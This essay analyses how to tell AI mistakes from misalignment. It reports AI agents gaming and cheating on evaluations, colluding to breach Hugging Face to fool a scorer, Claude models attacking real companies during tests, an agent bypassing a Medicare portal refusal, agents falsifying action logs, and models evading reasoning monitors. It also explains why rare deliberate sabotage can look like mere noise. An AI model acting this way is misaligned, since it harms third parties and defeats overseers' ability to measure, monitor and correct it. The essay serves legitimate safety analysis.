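Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions a year and one in 1,000 causes an accident, for a total of 1,000 accidents. A more capable successor causes an accident only once in 10,000 actions, so companies give it far more work and it takes 50 million actions a year. It causes 5,000 accidents a year, five times as many as its predecessor, even though each action is a tenth as likely to cause one.

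If n is the number of actions, p the probability that an action causes an accident, and h the average harm per accident, then

expected total harm = n × p × h.

If the chance of an accident per action falls tenfold, the expected total harm falls only if the number of actions multiplied by the average harm per accident grows less than tenfold. If its accidents were as harmful as its predecessor's, the successor would have caused the same expected total harm at 10 million actions. Its accidents might also be worse, because a company that trusts an agent may let it make payments or change live software.

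The next table divides the same invented accidents by cause.

| | First agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 1 million | 50 million |
| Accidents from lack of skill, per million actions | 950 | 50 |
| Accidents from a wrong aim, per million actions | 50 | 50 |
| Share of accidents from a wrong aim | 5% | 50% |
| Accidents per year | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The successor pursues wrong aims exactly as often per action as the first agent did. Wrong aims cause a larger share of its accidents only because it makes so few clumsy errors, so someone who saw only the share might wrongly conclude that its aims had got worse. But the number of accidents from wrong aims still rises from 50 to 2,500 a year.

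### Skills that models have gained

The evidence is clearest for failures of skill, many of which have become much rarer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour. About two years later, the best models completed over 40%.

A later test showed a skill appearing from one model generation to the next. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness, and asked models to take control of part of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper, with a median of 15.4 hours and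 $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The sample is also small, and 11 successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24% at the 95% confidence level. Even so, the change from no successes to success in every run is unlikely to be due to chance.

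As far as anyone can tell, Sol was trying to do what the testers asked but wasn't capable enough. Greater capability fixed that, as Shah and colleagues at DeepMind would predict for failures of this kind. But the models also gained the ability to break into networks. This helps a company that uses an agent to test its own defences, but an agent that attacks the wrong target can do more damage than its predecessor could. Greater capability therefore reduced p for one task but may have increased h for others.

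### How the Hot Mess study divides errors

It is much harder to measure how many failures come from a wrong aim. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Alexander Hägele and four colleagues published in January 2026, approaches the question indirectly. They asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They divided each model's error over repeated attempts into bias and variance:

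error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10, and one model always answers 14. Its average is 4 too high and its answers never vary, so its mean squared error is 4² + 0 = 16. Another model answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time. Its average is 10, but every answer is 4 away, so its mean squared error is 0 + 4² = 16. The two models have the same error, which is all bias in the first case and all variance in the second.

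The main measure in Hägele and colleagues' study is error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0% for the model that always answers 14 and 100% for the other model. It does not depend on how large the error is, so a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

They used several kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers advanced science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge
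- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems
- questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives
- an artificial task in which small networks imitated a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function

The larger models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they showed the model ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set. For the programming problems, they ran every agent 30 times and recorded which automatic tests its code passed.

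### Longer tasks and larger models

In every setting, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer about hard questions, so difficulty could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors in the longer attempts were considerably less consistent.

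Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved performance, and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to notice and correct its errors.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the latter trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions.

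The result was clearer on the artificial task, which used networks with about 47,000 to 5 million weights. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps.

The researchers also tested whether averaging answers reduces inconsistency. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E but did not change the bias. In the earlier example, averaging four answers from the erratic model would reduce its variance from 16 to 4, but any number of answers from the other model would still average 14. Averaging works for questions, but an agent usually cannot repeat an action, such as deleting a file, and average the results.

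Hägele and colleagues predict from these findings that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, greater capability would tend to change failures in the opposite direction from the one shown in the invented table above.

### Does a consistent error show a wrong aim?

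A system can make a consistent error because of ignorance rather than a wrong aim, as with Christiano's assistant and the apples. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) makes this objection to the artificial task. The smallest networks had a large bias because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they were aiming elsewhere, so a reduction in their bias is evidence of growing skill and very little evidence about aims.

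In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the researchers replied that he did not understand the contrast between ability and propensity, because a propensity is only a tendency to behave in some way. That position is consistent for someone who studies only behaviour, but it removes the connection with misalignment in Christiano's sense, which depends on what a system is trying to do.

An inconsistent error does not show that a model has no aim either. Suppose a test has only two results, and a model passes with probability q. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the total error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Therefore

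error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / (1 − q) = q.

A model that behaves well in 99 runs out of 100 and deliberately sabotages the other would have an error-incoherence of 99%. It would look erratic by this measure, even if it had waited for a run when it was unlikely to get caught. The researcher argued in his reply that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome its developers did not want. That is true of a schemer that acts at every opportunity, but a cautious one might act so rarely that its behaviour would count almost entirely as variance.

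The formula also implies that, on a single test of this kind, a more reliable model is automatically more incoherent. Some of any increase in incoherence with capability could therefore come from the formula itself. The formula does not explain the effect of longer reasoning, because the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

RobertM gave an extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the error is so small that the model could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The reply was that this would still be much better than error that was mostly bias, since any unwanted goal would differ between copies of the model and would not last. This is somewhat reassuring about plans that need many copies to cooperate for months, but less so when a single action can do serious damage.

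The two sides also disagreed about how model size affects coherence. RobertM said that in most experiments the larger models were at least as coherent as the smaller ones. The researcher answered that incoherence robustly increased with intelligence in two of the three settings. These were the artificial task and a survey in which some people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Eleven people's opinions and networks of at most 5 million weights are weak evidence about large language models, so RobertM has the better case here. The researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence, and they revised their summary.

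The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model made them. The correlation is real either way, so it can still be used to predict errors on long tasks, but the objection matters a great deal for conclusions about the models themselves. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies, so a single figure for it may not help much in preventing them.

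Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to their study. They divide bias into the difference between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second difference was negligible in their tasks, which had correct answers. The error of the robot that drives through the vase for a higher score would be entirely of this second kind. The researchers worry that as capability removes the other errors, this kind will dominate wherever developers have specified the objective badly. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, where the evidence is less encouraging.

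### Cheating on tests of ability

The clearest recent evidence of reward hacking comes from tests of what models can do. In June, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could not reliably measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated in a larger share of attempts than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

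METR normally reports a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR usually counts cheating as failure. For Sol, how METR counted cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

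| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers exclude those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these figures reliably measures the model's skill, because nobody knows how many of the four tasks it could have completed honestly. Excluding the four attempts also biases the result if the model cheats mainly on the hardest tasks. After METR discarded the attempts that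 involved cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and it does not regard its estimate under any of the three methods as robust.

Researchers usually assume that they can measure what a system is able to do before studying what it is trying to do. METR could not measure Sol's abilities without making a judgment about what Sol was trying to do. It relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

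Cheating also occurs outside METR's tests. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card for GPT-5.6, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. NIST, the US standards agency, lists examples from programming and computer security tests and divides them into finding the answers and exploiting the grader. Some models looked up published solutions, and others crashed a server when they were supposed to find a particular weakness in it.

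### Does cheating increase with capability?

A larger comparison suggests that cheating does not simply rise with capability. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, researchers used an AI monitor to look for cheating in computer security tests. They had not prompted any model to cheat, and every model did so in some attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives some of the rates:

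| Model | Attempts in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated. It attributes much of the variation to the details of each model's training, including alignment training. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 cheated more than the later GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had the highest rate in METR's tests. The two organisations used different tasks and instructions, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore of limited use.

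AISI's rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The institute also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and believes that undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

Cheating does not always show that a model has the wrong aim. When AISI asked the models about their actions afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often called it permitted. AISI thinks some models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. Shah and colleagues might call such a case a mistake if the rules were unclear. But in other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. A better understanding of the rules would not have prevented those cases.

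Even if models cheat no more often, the harm from cheating could grow. AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging when they succeed. It had already seen an early sign of this in a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. The systems' security held, so the attempt did no damage. A weaker model equally inclined to cheat might have given up earlier or never thought of using the outside service.

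In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. This and the July 2026 finding don't necessarily show that models' behaviour deteriorated sharply. The December statement concerned signs of autonomy in controlled experiments, and AISI had only recently begun to monitor for cheating, so better monitoring could account for much of the difference.

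### Attacks that nobody asked for

The results of a direct comparison of three OpenAI models are more worrying. In September 2026 AISI reported how often the models completed a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people rely on, during a simulated security test. The software was outside the scope of the test, and nobody had asked the models to attack it. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI also says in its summary that Astra does this "more frequently than previous OpenAI models".

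The test was designed to bring out this behaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model worked in an isolated environment and received a summary of earlier failed attempts. No real software was at risk. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation.

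The instructions also mattered. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks.

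The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% does not prove that Astra was more inclined to attack. A model has to attempt an attack and also succeed, so

share of runs with a complete attack = share with an attempt × success rate of attempts.

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Sol would then complete an attack in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.1%, nearly five times as often, entirely because Astra was more skilled. Astra may also have been more inclined to attack, since AISI found that it engaged more often in various parts of an attack, such as deceiving software developers with fake identities. But some of those steps also require skill, so they are an imperfect measure of inclination.

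The measure from *The Hot Mess of AI* would not help settle this. If we treated all the runs as attempts at one task and counted a completed attack as a failure, the formula for a pass-or-fail test would attribute 71% of Astra's error and 94% of Sol's to variance. Sol's failures would look more like industrial accidents and Astra's more like misalignment, only because Astra completed the attack more often.

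### Fewer warnings in everyday work

Evidence from more ordinary tasks favours the newer model. OpenAI ran a simulation based on tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, and reports that Astra received roughly half as many warnings for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts from the system card as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, across 54,218 tasks. If each model faced all the tasks, the rate fell from about one warning in 740 tasks to one in 1,600. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the warnings were independent of one another.

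However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, according to Socket. In one case that raised a serious warning, it bypassed an application's access controls to create users directly in a database. These warnings also come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what those tests can show.

The fall is still evidence against the view that wrong aims must become more common as models improve, but it is not good evidence that capability itself made the model safer. OpenAI says it changed several parts of the training process to improve alignment, from the pre-training text to the grading in reinforcement learning. Comparing two model generations cannot separate the effect of those changes from the effect of greater capability, and AISI's comparison of the same two models has the same weakness.

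The two results are compatible because they measure behaviour in different situations. If one in 10,000 everyday tasks put an agent in a situation like AISI's simulation, this would happen 100 times in a million tasks. In those cases, Sol would complete about 6 attacks and Astra about 29. The one-in-10,000 frequency is invented, and the real one may be far lower, especially with safeguards switched on.

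| Expected events per million tasks | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious warnings, at the rate in OpenAI's simulation | 1,346 | 627 |
| Complete attacks, at the rate in AISI's simulation | 6 | 29 |

Astra would cause 719 fewer ordinary incidents than Sol and 23 more attacks. A developer who looked only at the total number of incidents would barely notice the attacks. Astra would still do more harm in total than Sol if an attack did more than about 31 times as much harm as an ordinary incident, which seems a reasonable assumption for a supply-chain attack that reaches everyone who installs a popular program. If Astra did more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as Sol, it would also cause more ordinary incidents.

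How much we can learn from a fall in warnings also depends on how good the monitoring is. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, although this finding comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told them to try. AISI had already found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and concealment, the company would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR saw reason for concern in an incident where Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR says that an outside evaluator cannot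 settle this question with ordinary tests before release, because answering it requires access to the developer's internal systems.

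## Telling a mistake from misalignment in the incidents of 2026

METR gained some of this access the following month. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine the agents' records on its premises. Two later disclosures reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests for Anthropic, and that another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government website. Neither company wanted this to happen, but what the systems knew and were trying to do is harder to establish.

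### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. But some of the tasks were impossible, because the weakness gave no route to the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

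The agents were also supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 then joined the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on parts of its live data service and downloaded four private code repositories. On the way, they misused accounts and computing resources belonging to other companies' customers.

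About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It classed the behaviour as reward hacking and blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents.

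Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That makes misuse unlikely, but he was describing OpenAI's intentions, not the agents'.

### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. In August, however, METR found that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

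Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had already worked out a way to produce the flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

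| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 agents the main motive was the scorer, and for about 30 it was solutions or earlier records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The two organisations therefore disagree mostly about emphasis. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test by means they had been told not to use.

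The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up the check they expected, so they could have passed just by submitting their flags. The attack therefore depended on a false belief as well as a wrong aim. Better-informed agents would probably have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI would still have had models that cheated, and it might have mistaken their scores for skill.

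### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real organisations in six of them. Claude was supposed to find a flag in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look. The test machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

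The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs, it obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised each time that the company was real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude then used to get further into its systems. Claude had noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
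- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped.

Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

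Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", although it says the distinction is not perfectly sharp. A harness is the software through which a model receives its task and acts. Anthropic's view is convincing for the internal research model, which acted on false information from its developer and stopped when it learned the truth, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

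This explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models that recognised a real system carried on because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it also reports that Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of its four runs. The false instruction explains why the attacks in the other two runs began, but not why they continued.

Mythos 5 is the most difficult case. It believed it was in a simulation partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It also made great efforts to open the accounts it needed, and even tried to obtain money for a phone number. Anthropic says this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. A false belief can be an honest mistake, but this one also allowed the model to finish its task, and the model never reconsidered it as more evidence came in.

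### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had the much more ordinary task of finding information about public spending on medicines for an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. One of its sources was a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

On 18 June the website denied the agent some of the information it had requested. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got around the restriction, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The known harm was therefore a breach of government security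 and the cost of investigating it. TechRadar also reported that three other Australian agencies may have been affected, but nobody had confirmed this at the time.

OpenAI noticed the breach on 11 August, while looking for misaligned behaviour in its records. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. It said it had needed the time to validate and investigate the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the email, and his government set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether anybody had committed a crime and why the government's own systems missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that emails and text messages reveal delays within the government too.

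OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", which could describe either a mistake or misalignment. The refusal is the best public evidence of which it was. An agent that has just been denied a file has some reason to think it lacks permission, so misalignment seems more likely. But websites also refuse requests because of technical faults, and an agent might interpret a refusal as a fault it was supposed to work around. The public accounts do not include the agent's reasoning, so this conclusion is much less certain than the one about Hugging Face.

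### How the verdicts differ

The next table applies the main definitions to all three events.

| View | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 definition | Accident, through reward hacking | Accident, largely because simulated and real targets looked alike | Accident, with limited harm | Tasks, scores and training |
| Intent alignment | Agents were not trying to do what OpenAI wanted | Internal model was mostly trying; Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 are doubtful | Agent was probably not trying | What the model aims at |
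| DeepMind's categories | Misalignment | Mistakes at first, then arguably misalignment in Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 | Probably misalignment | Training and oversight for misalignment, better information for mistakes |
| System safety | Loss of control after several warnings | Loss of control because nobody checked the connection | Loss of control, then slow reporting | Containment, monitoring and response to alarms |
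| Structural risk | Possible contributing cause | Possible contributing cause | Possible contributing cause | Rules for all developers |

All three events fall in one category under the 2016 definition, because its only criteria are that the behaviour was harmful and unintended. The definition is much more useful for counting the events than for choosing a remedy.

Intent alignment and DeepMind's categories usually lead to the same classification of these incidents, but they may not for Mythos 5. If the model really believed it was in a simulation, it was trying to do what Anthropic had asked, and Christiano could call it aligned. For Shah and colleagues, the classification would also depend on where the belief came from. If training had rewarded the model for treating every realistic target as part of a test, they would class the result as misalignment, as they do with their imaginary trading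 system. Anthropic has not reported any evidence on whether training did this.

OpenAI did find evidence of this sort about its internal model. A review of earlier training showed that the model had sometimes been rewarded for going out of bounds. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the model. By DeepMind's definition, a cause within the training process points to misalignment, even if the agent never considered whether the attack was wrong.

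The difference between a mistake and misalignment had practical consequences in July. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked a weakness that earlier agents had used to take control of one of its internal services. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another weakness. Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open, and a correct configuration might well have prevented all three breaches. Removing the opportunity or correcting the information may be enough when a system acts on false information, but a capable system that knows it is breaking the rules may look for another way.

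### Missed warnings

The system safety view is strongest on the period before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and the company's technical report supplies the dates:

1. In May, agents in training began to leave messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity.
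2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the person on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
3. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service. Investigators found the next day that agents had gained administrator access to it.
4. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. The managers responsible for security incidents had not realised how significant the agents' messages were.
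5. On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents with the attack. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier.

As at Boeing, people inside the company had seen parts of the problem before anyone outside was harmed. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented this attack, whatever the agents' motives. Anthropic had simpler precautions available, and acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked for internet access beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. Its incidents began in April, but it identified them only in July.

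The agents' aims still matter despite these failures. Staff who dismissed the alert in June may have thought the test was just noisy, and might have acted differently if they had expected agents to work together against the controls. A hazard analysis for such a test has to include what the agents may try to do.

Structural risk fits these incidents least well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural if it would remain much the same had one actor behaved differently, but one company's decision could have prevented each of these events. Still, two competitors had similar failures within a few months, which suggests some shared causes. Both had switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do, and both relied on isolation that failed. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. A common standard for test environments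 would address this pattern better than separate fixes at each company. None of the accounts shows that competition caused the lapses, although haste would be a plausible explanation.

### Recorded reasoning

The main evidence of misalignment in the Hugging Face attack is what the agents wrote while they worked. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR had about 1,300 records that included this reasoning. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

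An agent that writes this has the relevant knowledge, so ignorance cannot excuse it. A few agents acted on their ethical doubts. One refused to join the attack. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for their consent, but dropped the idea when one objected. Such doubts rarely changed what agents did, however. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

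There are some grounds for trusting this reasoning. The agents were very interested in altering the record of their actions, which they thought the scorer would read, but they seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. If so, they had less reason to falsify it. METR also found little sign that they were trying to deceive human readers.

The evidence still has serious limits. Models do not always write down why they act, and AISI had found that they often cheat without mentioning it. Agents had also falsified actions in at least 96 of the records. The cases METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

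METR also relied on AI to read the records, most of which were extremely long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR saw no case of Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. These problems would probably make the agents look better than they were, so they weaken the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive humans, but not the finding that many agents knew they were out of bounds.

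Even accurate reasoning can leave it unclear whom an agent was trying to serve. Some agents treated the others as an authority, obeying assignments and asking for permission. In some cases they took risks with their own tasks because the results would help the group. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the improvised messages. An agent might therefore have seen another agent's request as a legitimate instruction. That would make its behaviour a little more like a mistake, although the original instructions had not authorised the attack.

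### Repeated runs

A single bad action may be a fluke, but if a model repeats it whenever it meets the same situation, the model probably has a settled tendency to act that way. Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs in which it recognised a real company, but four runs is a small sample. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a model that would stop about half the time.

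The sample is also biased. Anthropic searched for runs in which Claude had been able to reach the internet, but it reported as incidents only those in which Claude then gained unauthorised access to real systems. A run in which Opus 4.7 found the real company and stopped before breaking in would not have counted. The figure of six breaches in 141,006 runs may instead understate Claude's tendency to break in, because most of those runs may never have given it a chance to attack anything real. To estimate that tendency, Anthropic would need to know how many runs gave Claude the chance and what it did in each.

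Many more agents faced the choice at Hugging Face. Of 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. But they were reading one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent. If one agent's discovery persuaded 500 others, the records contain 500 decisions to join but only one test of whether an agent would start such an attack by itself.

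Comparing the models raises similar difficulties. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled experiment. Each model faced a different scenario, and the evidence that the target was real may have been clearer in some than in others. Testing all three models in all three scenarios, with targets that only seemed real, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scenario.

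Consistency alone cannot reveal a motive in any case, since a model that always believed it was in a simulation would attack every time.

### Changing one feature of the task

Experimenters can learn more by changing one condition and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For Anthropic's incidents, an obvious test is to tell the model truthfully that it has internet access and which systems it may attack. Anthropic thinks that clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. If a model stayed within those limits, its earlier attack would look like a mistake, but if it still attacked outside systems, ignorance would no longer explain its behaviour. Opus 4.7 continued after finding out for itself that the company was real, which already answers part of the question.

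For the Hugging Face agents, different changes would test different motives:

- If experimenters told the agents that the scorer checked only the flag, agents that wanted to fool the scorer should lose interest in outside systems. Agents that were gathering access for its own sake might continue.
- If every task had a legitimate solution, agents that cheated only out of necessity should stop.
- If the agents could not communicate, those that joined mainly because others had done so should stay out.

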